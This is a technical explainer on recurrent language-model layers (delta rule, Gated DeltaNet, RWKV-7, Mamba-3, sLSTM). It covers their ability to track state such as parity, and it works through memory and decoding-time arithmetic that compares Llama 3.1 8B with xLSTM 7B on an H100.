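Here I is the identity matrix, the key has length 1, and the gate βₜ sets how much of the old value the layer replaces. With βₜ = 1 and no decay, the state in the three-token example goes from (2, 0) to (2, 3) to (5, 3). A query for (1, 0) now returns exactly 5, because the third token's update removed the 2. Keys that partly overlap still interfere with each other.

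The same formula is one step of gradient descent on the squared difference between the value the state returns for the key and the value it should return, with βₜ as the learning rate. For this reason, some papers describe such layers as learning at test time.

Gated DeltaNet, which Songlin Yang, Jan Kautz and Ali Hatamizadeh introduced in 2024, adds Mamba-2's decay to the delta rule:

Sₜ = αₜ(I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ)Sₜ₋₁ + βₜkₜvₜᵀ

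The gate αₜ can quickly clear the whole state, for instance when the subject changes, while βₜ replaces individual entries. According to Lahoti and colleagues, recent large hybrid models have adopted Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2 as recurrent layers.

RWKV arrived at a similar rule from another direction. According to the RWKV project's version history, version 4 kept only vectors as its state. Version 5 introduced a matrix of 64 rows and 64 columns per head, and version 6 began computing the decay of each row from the input. RWKV-7, which Peng and colleagues presented in March 2025, has the update

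Sₜ = (diag(wₜ) − (aₜ ⊙ κ̂ₜ)κ̂ₜᵀ)Sₜ₋₁ + k̃ₜvₜᵀ

Its parts are as follows:

- The decay wₜ has one number for each row of the state, between 0.545 and 1. The lower bound keeps training stable.
- The removal key κ̂ₜ determines which value the layer deletes. It is the ordinary key after multiplication by a learned vector, rescaled to length 1.
- The in-context learning rate aₜ has the role of βₜ but with a separate number, between 0 and 1, for each row.
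- The replacement key k̃ₜ is the key under which the layer writes. A learned vector sets how closely the strength of writing follows aₜ.
- The value vₜ is, in every layer after the first, a mixture of the layer's own value and the first layer's. Another gate sets the proportions.

The query, which RWKV calls the receptance, reads the state. The layer then normalises the result, adds a bonus for the current token and applies an output gate. Before computing any of these quantities, it mixes each token's vector with the preceding token's. RWKV-7 can delete under one key and write under another, whereas Gated DeltaNet uses the same key for both and has one decay and one learning rate per head.

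The first feature announced for the next version, RWKV-8 (Heron), is DeepEmbed, which adds a learned vector for every token in the vocabulary. This vector scales the output of the feed-forward part, so it doesn't affect the state update. A second component is ROSA (Rapid Online Suffix Automaton). *ROSA as Differentiable Sparse Retrieval with an Exact Suffix Automaton*, an independent implementation, attributes the design to Bo Peng, RWKV's original developer, and describes it as long-range retrieval over an internal stream of discrete codes. A suffix automaton indexes all the substrings of a sequence, so it can find an earlier passage that matches the most recent codes. The index grows with the text, so a model that uses it no longer has constant memory. ROSA can also work alongside attention. *ROSA-Tuning* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) runs it on the CPU to find relevant earlier positions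 for pretrained models with efficient attention. The reasoning models on RWKV's home page still use version 7.

### Why a positive factor cannot track parity

State tracking is the ability to keep an exact running result. The standard test is the parity task from the previous section, in which a model decides whether a bit string has an odd number of 1s. One bit of memory is enough, because each 1 flips the bit and each 0 leaves it unchanged. Programs contain similar problems, such as a flag that a loop switches on and off. *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (Grazzi, Siems and Zela, 2024) suggests that poor state tracking may make models worse at working out what code does.

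To see why the mLSTM and Mamba-2 fail, consider a string consisting only of ones. All the tokens are the same, so the first layer multiplies its state by the same factor a and adds the same amount b every time. Each number s in the state then follows

sₜ = a·sₜ₋₁ + b

Subtracting one step from the next gives sₜ₊₁ − sₜ = a(sₜ − sₜ₋₁). If a is positive, every change has the same sign as the one before it, so s can only keep rising or keep falling. If a is also below 1, the changes shrink and s approaches a fixed value, so a computer with limited precision soon stores the same number at every step. That means s can't track parity, which has to alternate forever. Adding layers doesn't help, because once the first layer settles, the second receives the same input at every step and settles too.

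In the remaining case, a is exactly 1 and s counts the ones. A later layer could in principle compute whether the count is odd, but the count doesn't stay exact. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format for neural networks, 256 + 1 rounds to 256.

Grazzi and colleagues prove that a linear recurrent network with finite precision can't solve parity if every transition matrix has only positive eigenvalues. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix scales vectors along a particular direction. *Parity Requires Unified Input Dependence and Negative Eigenvalues in SSMs* (2025) cites a related proof by Sarrof and colleagues that multi-layer models with non-negative diagonal transitions, such as Mamba, can recognise all star-free languages (patterns that don't require counting in cycles) but not parity. Both proofs concern strings of any length. A trained model may still get short strings right, so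 researchers usually train on short strings and test on longer ones.

### Flipping and rotating the state

A negative factor lets the state track whether the number of ones in a string is odd or even. The state starts at 1, and the update rule multiplies it by −1 for each one and by 1 for each zero, adding nothing. For the string 1, 0, 1, 1, the state becomes −1, −1, 1 and then −1, and the final −1 means that the number of ones is odd.

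The factor must also depend on the input. A layer that multiplies by −1 at every token tracks whether the length of the string is even or odd, not whether the number of ones is. S4D, an older state space model with negative eigenvalues but fixed transitions, fails at parity for this reason. *Parity Requires Unified Input Dependence and Negative Eigenvalues in SSMs* also argues that both properties must be in the same layer.

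Mamba-3 uses a rotation instead. Rotating a pair of numbers by 180 degrees changes the sign of both, so the layer can also track parity by rotating 180 degrees for each 1 and not rotating for each 0. With rotations of 120 degrees, the state returns to its starting point after three 1s, so the layer can count modulo 3. A single real factor can't do this, because the only repeating pattern it can produce is an alternation between two values. Grazzi and colleagues prove that counting modulo 3 requires non-triangular transitions, in which entries of the state can influence one another in both directions.

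The delta rule needs only a larger range for its gate. The matrix I − βkkᵀ multiplies the component of the state along k by 1 − β and leaves everything at right angles to k unchanged. With β between 0 and 1, that factor is never negative. If β can go up to 2, the factor can reach −1, and the matrix then reflects the state as in a mirror. With k = (1, −1)/√2 and β = 2, the reflection is

I − 2kkᵀ = [0 1; 1 0]

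which swaps the two rows of the state. Two reflections in a row make a rotation by twice the angle between their keys, so this version can count in longer cycles too if it spreads the work over several tokens.

RWKV-7 allows eigenvalues in only part of the negative range, down to about 0.545 − 1 = −0.455, so flipping a number's sign also shrinks its magnitude by more than half. Peng and colleagues write that they restricted the range because training became unstable with the full one.

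| Layer | Transition Aₜ | New entry | Eigenvalues of Aₜ |
|---|---|---|---|
| mLSTM | fₜ | iₜkₜvₜᵀ | 0 to 1 |
| Mamba-2 | αₜ | Δₜkₜvₜᵀ | 0 to 1 |
| Mamba-3 | αₜRₜ | λₜΔₜkₜvₜᵀ plus a share of the previous pair | complex, of size up to 1 |
| Gated DeltaNet | αₜ(I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ) | βₜkₜvₜᵀ | 0 to 1, or −1 to 1 with the larger gate range |
| RWKV-7 | diag(wₜ) − (aₜ ⊙ κ̂ₜ)κ̂ₜᵀ | k̃ₜvₜᵀ | about −0.455 to 1 |

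Experiments agree with the theory. Lahoti and colleagues trained small models on short sequences of parity and two kinds of modular arithmetic, then tested them on longer ones. They report accuracy scaled so that random guessing scores about 0 and a perfect model scores 100.

| Layer | Parity | Modular arithmetic | Modular arithmetic with brackets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2 | 0.90 | 47.81 | 0.88 |
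| Mamba-3 without rotation | 2.27 | 1.49 | 0.72 |
| Mamba-3 with rotation by position only | 1.56 | 20.70 | 2.62 |
| Mamba-3 | 100.00 | 98.51 | 87.75 |
| Gated DeltaNet, eigenvalues −1 to 1 | 100.00 | 99.25 | 93.50 |

The third row shows that the rotation works only when it depends on the input. A rotation based on position alone turns the state by the same angle for a zero as for a one, and a model that uses it does no better than guessing on parity. Gated DeltaNet with the larger gate range does at least as well as Mamba-3 on all three tasks.

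It is less clear how much state tracking helps with ordinary text. Earlier state space models often used complex numbers, which developers dropped because they didn't improve language modelling. According to Lahoti and colleagues, the simpler transitions largely preserved language modelling performance but lost the ability to track parity. Grazzi and colleagues, however, trained models of 1.3 billion parameters with negative eigenvalues and report stable training, competitive language modelling and promising results on code and mathematics. Peng and colleagues, whose transition has a different structure, did not find training as stable.

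### The sLSTM

xLSTM's other cell tracks state by a different method. The sLSTM is a modified version of the LSTM from the previous section, with an exponential input gate and a normaliser:

cₜ = fₜ ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ ⊙ zₜ

nₜ = fₜ ⊙ nₜ₋₁ + iₜ

hₜ = oₜ ⊙ (cₜ / nₜ), where zₜ = tanh(Wxₜ + Rhₜ₋₁ + b)

Each gate is computed like zₜ, but with its own weights and a different function in place of the tanh. The input gate uses an exponential, the output gate uses a sigmoid, and the forget gate uses either an exponential or a sigmoid. All of these formulas include hₜ₋₁, the cell's previous output, so what the cell keeps and writes can depend on what it has already stored.

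One such cell can track parity even though its forget gate is always positive. When it reads a zero, it sets the forget gate close to 1 and the input gate close to 0, so the memory stays as it is. When it reads a one, it sets the forget gate close to 0 and writes a new value zₜ, which it computes as the tanh of a large negative multiple of hₜ₋₁. If the previous output was close to 1, the new value is close to −1, and vice versa. The tanh also pushes the result back towards 1 or −1 each time, so small errors don't build up over a long string as they can in a purely linear update.

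The same dependence on hₜ₋₁ prevents parallel training, as in the original LSTM. The sLSTM also stores less than the mLSTM because its memory is a vector rather than a matrix.

Beck and colleagues left the sLSTM out of their 7B model to maximize speed while keeping strong language modelling. Every factor on the mLSTM's state is positive, so xLSTM 7B can't track parity over strings of unlimited length in a single pass. Its developers gave up the state tracking that the sLSTM could do in exchange for parallel training. Mamba-3 and the delta-rule layers can train in parallel and still track parity, although they keep the other limits of linear updates.

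### What a fixed number of layers can compute

Some layers fail at parity, an easy problem, because of the sign of one factor. A much wider group of models, including Transformers, appears unable to solve certain other problems. The theory behind this comes from circuit complexity, which studies how many layers of logic gates a problem requires. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers, however long the input. The number of gates may grow only polynomially with the input's length, and each gate can take a majority vote over any number of inputs. In the larger class NC¹, the number of layers may grow with the logarithm of the input's length.

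Merrill and colleagues showed that Transformers and state space models with diagonal transitions can only compute functions in TC⁰, assuming a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision. For a diagonal recurrence, the reason is close to what makes parallel training possible. The state expands into long sums and products of numbers, which threshold circuits can compute in a fixed number of layers, so a shallow circuit can compute the result of thousands of sequential state updates.

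Tracking five objects through a long series of swaps, as in a shell game with five cups, is probably beyond TC⁰. This problem is among the hardest in NC¹, so a TC⁰ solution would mean that the two classes are equal, and the standard conjecture is that they are not. The order of the swaps matters, since swapping cups 1 and 2 and then cups 2 and 3 gives a different result from the reverse order. In the mLSTM and Mamba-2, the factors are plain numbers, which give the same product in any order. Mamba-3's rotations within one plane don't depend on order either. They let it count in cycles, but its transition is diagonal in complex notation, so the TC⁰ limit still applies. Parity is in TC⁰, so this limit doesn't explain why Mamba-2 fails at it.

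Peng and colleagues prove that, if the conjecture holds, RWKV-7 can solve problems outside TC⁰. Their construction for the five objects uses one layer with five heads, each of which tracks one object. For each swap, every head applies the matching reflection, and at the end the network checks whether each object is back where it started.

The result extends to every regular language, meaning every problem that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can solve by reading the input once. One token can rearrange all n states of such a machine, but one RWKV-7 update can only swap or copy a single pair, so the proof handles the input in blocks of n tokens. Three layers look up the combined effect of a block and split it into n swaps and copies. A fourth layer carries these out, one per token, while the next block arrives.

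The theorem applies to a slightly different version of the architecture from the released models. The proof multiplies the deletion term by 2, whereas the released models use 1. Peng and colleagues point out that halving both this multiplier and the decay gives the same result at a smaller scale, and normalisation then removes the difference. But that would require a decay of 0.5, and the released models can't go below 0.545. The lookup tables can also require feed-forward parts whose width grows exponentially with the number of states, and the theorem doesn't show that training would find the solution.

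In experiments, RWKV-7 came close to what the theory predicts. Peng and colleagues trained models to multiply long sequences of elements from three mathematical groups, a generalisation of the swapping problem, and measured how many layers each architecture needed to exceed 95% accuracy. RWKV-7 did better than Transformers, Mamba and S4, and slightly worse than classical recurrent networks, which can recognise any regular language with a single layer.

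### How a chain of thought adds serial steps

These limits apply to a single pass through the network. During decoding, each new token passes through all the layers again, so the fixed-depth assumption no longer holds for either Transformers or recurrent models. A model with 32 layers that writes 1,000 tokens performs up to 32,000 layers of computation in sequence, each of which can depend on the one before.

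For parity, the model can write the running result after each bit. Given 1, 0, 1, 1, it writes 1, 1, 0, 1. Each step combines only the last result and the next bit, which a shallow network can do. The same method works for the five cups if the model writes their order after every swap. Transformers and Mamba models can therefore solve state-tracking problems by reasoning in text, even though they can't solve them reliably in a single pass.

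Tracking the parity of 1,000 bits by writing out each step requires about 1,000 generated tokens, while a layer that tracks parity internally computes the answer by the end of prefill, which is much faster. More expressive updates could therefore shorten some chains of thought, but only where the layer can track the intermediate results.

Writing out the steps also requires access to the input. A Transformer can look up each bit of the prompt in its KV cache when it needs it. A recurrent model has read the whole prompt before it starts to write, so it has to retrieve each bit from its state. A chain of thought gives it more serial steps but no more memory. The state has a fixed number of bits, so it can be in only a fixed number of distinct states, however many tokens the model writes. xLSTM 7B's state takes up about 134 megabytes, which allows so many distinct states that errors in retrieving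 stored items will be a problem long before the model runs out of them.

When Peng and colleagues released RWKV-7, they expected it to suit efficient chain-of-thought reasoning well but had barely tested this because they lacked suitable tools for reinforcement learning. The RWKV project has since released the RWKV7-G1 series of reasoning models. The largest version listed in the project's history has 2.9 billion parameters.

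## What generation costs in memory and time, with worked numbers

A chain of thought gives a model more serial steps, but each step takes time, and the sequence occupies memory until it ends. We can calculate both the time and the memory from the model's dimensions and a few hardware figures. The examples below compare Llama 3.1 8B, a Transformer from Meta, with xLSTM 7B on one H100 GPU. The GPU has 80 GB of memory, moves 3.35 terabytes (TB) per second to or from that memory, and performs up to 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers.

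Figures not labeled as measurements are bounds calculated from these specifications. Sequence counts and tokens per second are upper bounds, and times are lower bounds. Real servers do worse. Finn, in *Inference Arithmetic*, says they reach 20 to 50% of theoretical peak throughput, citing benchmarks of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

### The size of the cache and of the state

For every token, each attention layer of a Transformer stores one key and one value per key–value head:

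cache bytes per token = 2 × layers × key–value heads × head dimension × bytes per number

Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, each with 8 key–value heads of dimension 128, and normally stores each number in 2 bytes. Its keys and values therefore take 2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 131,072 bytes per token. *Memory bandwidth and latency for KV load* (2025) gives the same figure for Llama 3 8B. At this size, 32,768 tokens take 4 GiB, or about 4.3 GB, and the 7,800-token programming exercise from the first section would take about 1 GB.

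Cache size per token varies widely between models. Raschka's *kv cache calculations* gives 147,456 bytes for Qwen3 8B and about 1.6 million for Ouro-Thinking 2.6B, a looped model that keeps a separate cache for each of its four passes. The growing part of DeepSeek V4.1-Flash's compressed cache takes 3,200 bytes per token.

A recurrent model with matrix states needs

state bytes = layers × heads × key length × value length × bytes per number

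For xLSTM 7B this is 32 × 8 × 256 × 512 × 4 = 134,217,728 bytes, or 134.2 MB, at any text length. The final factor is 4 bytes per number, assuming 32-bit numbers. The normaliser and stabiliser add another 0.2%.

Designers can choose the size of the state without changing the width of the model. In xLSTM 7B, the number of heads times the value length must equal the model's width of 4,096, and keys are half as long as values. Fewer heads therefore mean larger matrices and more memory in total. Beck and colleagues trained versions with 4 to 32 heads. The state shrank from 268 MB with 4 heads to 34 MB with 32, while perplexity stayed between 9.52 and 9.58. They chose 8 heads so that a lack of memory would not constrain the model.

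### Where the two are equal

Llama 3.1 8B's key-value cache grows by 131,072 bytes per token, while xLSTM 7B's recurrent state stays at 134,217,728 bytes, so the two use the same amount of memory per sequence at 1,024 tokens. Llama uses less memory for shorter sequences and more for longer ones, reaching 32 times as much at 32,768 tokens.

Beck and colleagues' own table equates the same 134.2 MB state with only 128 tokens of cache. Two assumptions explain the difference:

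- Their comparison model is a Transformer of the same width whose heads don't share keys and values. It stores 2 × 32 × 4,096 = 262,144 numbers per token. In Llama 3.1 8B, each group of four query heads shares one key–value head, so the model stores only 65,536.
- The state contains 33,554,432 numbers, and dividing by 262,144 gives 128. This division is a fair comparison of memory only if both models use the same number of bytes per number. But the figure of 134.2 MB assumes 4 bytes, and a cache normally uses 2.

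The first assumption accounts for a factor of 4 and the second for a factor of 2, which together explain the difference between break-even lengths of 128 and 1,024 tokens (128 × 4 × 2 = 1,024). Using 128 would make the recurrent model's advantage at 32,768 tokens appear to be 256-fold instead of 32-fold.

### How many sequences fit on one GPU

At 2 bytes per parameter, the 8 billion parameters of Llama 3.1 8B take 16 GB of the 80 GB of memory, leaving 64 GB for caches. The 6.87 billion parameters of xLSTM 7B take 13.7 GB, leaving 66.3 GB for states. The table shows how many sequences of a given length fit in the remaining memory.

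| Tokens per sequence | Llama 3.1 8B: cache per sequence | Llama 3.1 8B: sequences, at most | xLSTM 7B: sequences, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 67 MB | 953 | 493 |
| 1,024 | 134 MB | 476 | 493 |
| 8,192 | 1.1 GB | 59 | 493 |
| 32,768 | 4.3 GB | 14 | 493 |
| 131,072 | 17.2 GB | 3 | 493 |

At 32,768 tokens, the Transformer can fit 14 sequences in memory, while xLSTM 7B can fit roughly 490. Nearly all of this 35-fold difference comes from xLSTM 7B using less memory per sequence, and the rest comes from its smaller weights.

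The table assumes the worst case for the Transformer. On a busy server, some sequences have just started while others are nearly finished. If their lengths are spread evenly between 0 and 32,768 tokens, the average cache is half as large and about 29 sequences fit. But the server then has to assign memory as each cache grows, which a recurrent model doesn't require. Raschka notes that both models usually use more memory than the amount calculated from such formulas, because of padding and temporary buffers.

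Lahoti and colleagues wanted to compare Mamba-3 with Llama 3.2 1B, a Transformer, on 128 sequences, each with a 16,384-token prompt and an output of the same length. Llama needed more than the H100's 80 GB of memory, so they ran it on 16 sequences and multiplied the time by eight.

### Why decoding is memory-bound

To generate one token, the GPU uses every weight once, in one multiplication and one addition. When running Llama 3.1 8B on a single sequence, it therefore performs about 16 billion operations and reads 16 GB of weights per token. The operations take 0.016 milliseconds at the H100's top speed, but reading the weights takes 4.8 milliseconds, so the arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time.

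Arithmetic intensity is the number of operations divided by the number of bytes moved, which is 1 operation per byte in this example. An H100 can perform 989 trillion operations in the time it takes to move 3.35 trillion bytes, so it needs about 295 operations per byte to keep its arithmetic units busy. Below that ratio, memory speed determines how long the work takes. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) gives the ratio as 133 for NVIDIA's V100 of 2017 and 292 for the newer B200, so the B200 doesn't relieve the problem.

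Prefill is different because the GPU reads each weight once and applies it to all the prompt's tokens. A 300-token prompt has an arithmetic intensity of about 300 for the weights, which is just enough to keep the GPU's arithmetic units busy. Decoding a batch of 300 sequences has the same intensity.

But batching helps only with the weights, because each sequence has its own cache or state. *Serving LLaMA 3-70B on TPUs*, a chapter of the online book *How to Scale Your Model*, therefore splits the time per step into time for the weights and time for attention. The first is limited by arithmetic or memory bandwidth, whichever is slower, and the second is always limited by memory bandwidth.

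### Time per step

As long as memory is the bottleneck, the shortest possible time for a step is the number of bytes moved divided by the bandwidth:

Transformer: (weights + sequences × tokens so far × cache bytes per token) ÷ bandwidth

Recurrent model: (weights + sequences × 2 × state bytes) ÷ bandwidth

The factor of 2 arises because a recurrent layer changes its whole state at every token, so the GPU has to read the state and write it back. A Transformer reads the whole cache but writes only one new entry per layer. The two models therefore have equal memory traffic at 2,048 tokens instead of 1,024.

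| Sequences | Tokens so far in each | Llama 3.1 8B, at least | xLSTM 7B, at least | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 4.8 ms | 4.2 ms | 1.2 |
| 1 | 32,768 | 6.1 ms | 4.2 ms | 1.4 |
| 1 | 131,072 | 9.9 ms | 4.2 ms | 2.4 |
| 14 | 1,024 | 5.3 ms | 5.2 ms | 1.0 |
| 14 | 32,768 | 22.7 ms | 5.2 ms | 4.4 |

The recurrent model gains little when generating one short sequence. Its advantage in the first row comes entirely from its smaller weights, since at 1,024 tokens its state causes more memory traffic than the Transformer's cache. Even at 32,768 tokens, the cache for one sequence takes 4.3 GB, much less than the 16 GB of weights.

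The time needed to read the caches depends on the total number of tokens they hold, which is the sequence length times the batch size. Reading the caches takes as long as reading the weights when this total reaches about 122,000 tokens (16 GB of weights divided by 131,072 bytes of cache per token). That could be one sequence of 122,000 tokens, 14 sequences of 8,700, or 120 sequences of about 1,000.

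In the last row, xLSTM 7B still leaves most of the GPU's memory empty. With 490 sequences, a step takes at least 43 milliseconds, so the GPU generates at most 11,300 tokens per second. Llama 3.1 8B, with 14 sequences, generates at most 616 tokens per second. The recurrent model runs 35 times as many sequences, but its throughput is only about 18 times as high. It loses roughly half the advantage because it has to write its states back to memory.

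Each user also waits longer for a token in the large batch, 43 milliseconds instead of 23. A step takes longer as the memory fills. Reading all 80 GB of an H100 once takes 24 milliseconds, and *Entries for July 14, 2026* (2026), a set of personal notes, gives about 15 milliseconds for NVIDIA's Rubin generation.

At short lengths, the Transformer is faster. When every sequence is 1,024 tokens long and both models fill the GPU, it generates up to 20,000 tokens per second, while xLSTM 7B still generates only 11,300. A server that mostly writes short answers to short prompts would slow down if it switched from the Transformer to xLSTM 7B.

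These bounds have the right form but underestimate the time per step. For the 1.5-billion-parameter Mamba-3 with 128 sequences, the same calculation gives at least 2.8 milliseconds per step with a 16-bit state, but Lahoti and colleagues' measurements imply about 7.6 milliseconds. In *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, Beck and colleagues replace the specified bandwidth with a fitted effective one and add a constant overhead per step, and the resulting estimates closely match their measured step times for both architectures.

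### The cost of a whole answer

The Transformer's steps get slower as the text grows, so the cost of a complete answer requires a sum. If the prompt has P tokens and the model generates G more, the first generated token requires reading about P cache entries and the last about P + G. Adding up all the steps gives

cache traffic = cache bytes per token × (P × G + G(G + 1)/2)

state traffic = 2 × state bytes × G

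The first formula contains G², so doubling a long output roughly quadruples the cache traffic when the prompt is short. The second grows only linearly with G. The next table assumes one sequence with a negligible prompt, and its times include reading the weights at every step.

| Generated tokens | Cache traffic, Llama 3.1 8B | State traffic, xLSTM 7B | Total time, Llama 3.1 8B, at least | Total time, xLSTM 7B, at least |
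|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,768 | 70 TB | 9 TB | 178 s | 137 s |
| 65,536 | 281 TB | 18 TB | 397 s | 274 s |
| 131,072 | 1,126 TB | 35 TB | 962 s | 548 s |

From the first row to the last, the output becomes 4 times as long and the Transformer's total time becomes 5.4 times as long, far less than the 16 times that quadratic growth would give. Reading the weights takes more time than reading the cache throughout, and that time grows linearly. In a batch, the quadratic part becomes noticeable at shorter output lengths. If 14 sequences each generate 32,768 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B needs at least 451 seconds and xLSTM 7B at least 171. That ratio of 2.6 is lower than the 4.4 for the final step because the caches were small for much of the run.

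A constant-size state reduces memory traffic more for one long chain of thought than for many short attempts. Suppose Llama 3.1 8B generates 120,000 tokens. As a single chain of thought, they cause about 944 TB of cache traffic. As sixteen separate attempts of 7,500 tokens each, they cause only 59 TB, because each token reads only its own attempt's cache. The state traffic of xLSTM 7B is 32 TB in both cases. The reduction is therefore about 30-fold for the single chain but less than twofold for the sixteen attempts.

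With parallel attempts of this length, xLSTM's main advantage is memory. Sixteen simultaneous attempts use 15.7 GB of Transformer cache by the end, the same as the single long attempt, while sixteen xLSTM states take 2.1 GB. The GPU could hold about 65 such attempts with the Transformer and about 490 with xLSTM.

### The idle arithmetic in a recurrent step

Once a recurrent model is generating enough sequences to fill the GPU's memory, reading and writing their states becomes the bottleneck. In the example with 490 sequences, this accounts for about 90% of the memory traffic, and the GPU does little arithmetic on the states.

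In one head of Mamba-2, with keys of length N and values of length P, each token takes roughly 5NP operations, of which 3NP update the state and 2NP read it with the query. At 2 bytes per number, the state occupies 2NP bytes, so the arithmetic intensity is about 2.5 operations per byte.

Lahoti and colleagues compare this figure with the 295 operations per byte that an H100 needs to reach its full arithmetic capacity, so the state update can use less than 1% of that capacity. They count only the read of the state, and including the write would halve the intensity to about 1.25. Larger batches don't raise the intensity, because the operations and the bytes both grow in proportion to the number of sequences.

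Attention also does little arithmetic for each byte it reads. In Llama 3.1 8B, four query heads share each key and value that the GPU reads, which gives about 4 operations per byte. Both architectures leave the arithmetic units mostly idle at this point, but the recurrent model moves fewer bytes once the text is long.

### Mamba-3's multi-input, multi-output update

If the GPU is waiting for memory anyway, a layer can do more arithmetic on each state at almost no cost in time. Mamba-3's multi-input, multi-output (MIMO) version is an attempt to use that spare capacity. The standard version writes one key–value pair per token in each head. The MIMO version writes R pairs, and Lahoti and colleagues set R to 4. Without the rotation and the trapezoidal rule, the update is

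Sₜ = αₜSₜ₋₁ + ΔₜKₜVₜᵀ

where Kₜ is a matrix with R keys as its columns and Vₜ a matrix with R values. The layer also reads the state with R queries, then gates the R results and combines them into one output. Each token can therefore change the state in four directions and look up four things, while the state stays the same size.

The operations rise to about 4NPR + NP. For keys of length 128 and values of length 64, that is 139,000 operations per head instead of 41,000, or 3.4 times as many. Memory traffic increases by only 11%, from the additional keys, values and queries. The product KₜVₜᵀ is also a matrix multiplication, so the GPU can compute it on its fast tensor cores. Arithmetic intensity rises from 2.4 to 7.3 by Lahoti and colleagues' formulas, which is still far below 295.

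Producing four keys, values and queries could also have required many more parameters. Mamba's heads share their keys and queries, so extra ones add few weights. Values differ between heads, so the layer still computes one value per head and scales its entries by learned factors to produce four versions. To keep the total parameter count equal, Lahoti and colleagues narrowed the feed-forward parts of the 1.5-billion-parameter model by 6.6%.

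At that size, the MIMO version lowered perplexity from 10.35 to 10.24 and raised average accuracy on a set of language benchmarks from 56.4% to 57.6%. On an H100 with 128 sequences, its decoding kernel took 0.179 milliseconds, compared with 0.156 for the standard version and 0.203 for Mamba-2. The MIMO kernel was therefore about 15% slower than the standard one while doing more than three times the arithmetic.

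The extra computation slows prompt reading and training, which process many tokens at once and so already keep the arithmetic units busy. Reading 128 prompts of 16,384 tokens took 19.4 seconds instead of 16.2, and the training kernels ran at about half the speed. A developer who expects a model to generate far more tokens than it reads may accept this slowdown.

MIMO alone doesn't shrink the state or let more sequences fit on a GPU, but it improves quality, so developers can give up that improvement to use a smaller state. In tests with 440-million-parameter models, the MIMO version with a state size of 64 matched the perplexity of Mamba-2 with a state size of 128. Halving the state halves its memory traffic and makes room for about twice as many sequences.

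## The case for purely recurrent models

Developers who favor purely recurrent models argue that if generation accounts for most of the cost of running a model, recurrent layers should replace attention throughout the network because they generate text with constant memory and compute per token. Keeping even a few attention layers would bring back a cache that grows with the text.

Sepp Hochreiter, one of the LSTM's inventors, and his colleagues in Linz have made the most systematic case for purely recurrent models, with a 7-billion-parameter xLSTM and a study of how the architecture scales. The RWKV project is the strictest about avoiding attention, and its home page advertises the architecture as "100% attention-free". Mamba's developers see the same problem with Transformers but only partly agree on the solution. Lahoti and colleagues train purely recurrent Mamba-3 models, yet they expect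 recurrent layers to appear mostly in hybrid models, because their Transformer was much better at retrieving details from earlier text.

The case for purely recurrent models depends on more than constant memory and compute per token. They also have to learn about as much as Transformers from the same training budget, and keep doing so as models grow.

### The speed of xLSTM 7B

Before xLSTM 7B, no xLSTM had exceeded about 1.4 billion parameters or 300 billion training tokens. Beck and colleagues trained xLSTM 7B on 2.3 trillion tokens with 128 H100 GPUs, after redesigning the layers for speed. The older design widened each token's vector before the mLSTM and had no separate feed-forward network. The new one runs the mLSTM at the model's normal width and adds a feed-forward network after it, as in a Transformer, so large matrix multiplications make up more of the computation. At 1.4 billion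 parameters, the new design trained 3.5 times as fast as the old one, but its perplexity was slightly higher, at 12.68 compared with 12.46.

Beck and colleagues measured generation speed by having each model read a prompt and then generate 100 tokens. xLSTM 7B ran at the same speed regardless of prompt length, while the Llama models slowed down as prompts got longer. xLSTM 7B was about 50% faster than the Mamba models, and faster than Llama even with no prompt. It also read prompts about 70% faster than Codestral Mamba, a model based on Mamba-2. The team attributes most of the lead over Mamba to the redesigned layers, so the lead reflects good engineering around the recurrence more than a better update rule.

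The generation tests used one H100, a batch size of 1 and Hugging Face transformers, a general-purpose model library, with some additional optimisation. The Transformer should compare better at this batch size than at larger ones. By the bounds in the previous section, Llama 3.1 8B's minimum step time for a single sequence at 32,768 tokens is only 1.4 times xLSTM 7B's, because both models spend most of the step reading their weights.

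The software probably has the opposite effect. In *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, Beck and colleagues ran a similar test with models of several sizes. After a prompt of 16,000 tokens, the largest xLSTM, with 6.9 billion parameters, generated a token faster than the smallest Transformer in the test, with 162 million. At 2 bytes per number, the small Transformer has to read less than 1 GB per step, cache included, which an H100 can do in about 0.3 milliseconds. The large xLSTM needs at least 4.2 milliseconds, so the small Transformer, which was slower, must have taken more than ten times as long as its memory traffic required. xLSTM's flat speed follows from its design, but the size of its lead in these tests depends heavily on how efficiently the library runs attention at a batch size of 1.

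### Accuracy and the training data

Beck and colleagues tested xLSTM 7B on the six benchmarks of Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which cover reasoning, knowledge, mathematics and instruction following. The table gives the scores they reported for some of the models, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | Type | Average | Mathematics | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xLSTM 7B | recurrent | 0.260 | 0.036 | 0.244 |
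| Llama 3.1 8B | Transformer | 0.275 | 0.042 | 0.125 |
| DCLM-7B | Transformer | 0.282 | 0.030 | 0.228 |
| Falcon-Mamba-7B | recurrent | 0.290 | 0.039 | 0.335 |
| Zamba2-7B | hybrid | 0.336 | 0.114 | 0.375 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Transformer | 0.379 | 0.165 | 0.359 |

xLSTM 7B looks close to Llama 3.1 8B, but only because Llama did so badly at following instructions. Without that benchmark, the averages are 0.264 for xLSTM and 0.305 for Llama. Qwen2.5-7B is far ahead of both, especially in mathematics, where long chains of reasoning are most useful.

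Beck and colleagues attribute the gap to training data. Several of the competing models had much larger datasets, and the team believes xLSTM 7B could match the best 7B models with more and better text, including more mathematics and code earlier in training. DCLM-7B provides a rough check because it is a Transformer of similar size trained mostly on the same data collection. It leads xLSTM 7B by 0.022, compared with 0.119 for Qwen2.5-7B, which is consistent with data accounting for most of Qwen's lead. Data may not explain DCLM-7B's smaller lead, although the two models' training mixtures weren't identical. That lead is largest on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning across many subjects, where DCLM-7B scored 0.312 and xLSTM 7B scored 0.242.

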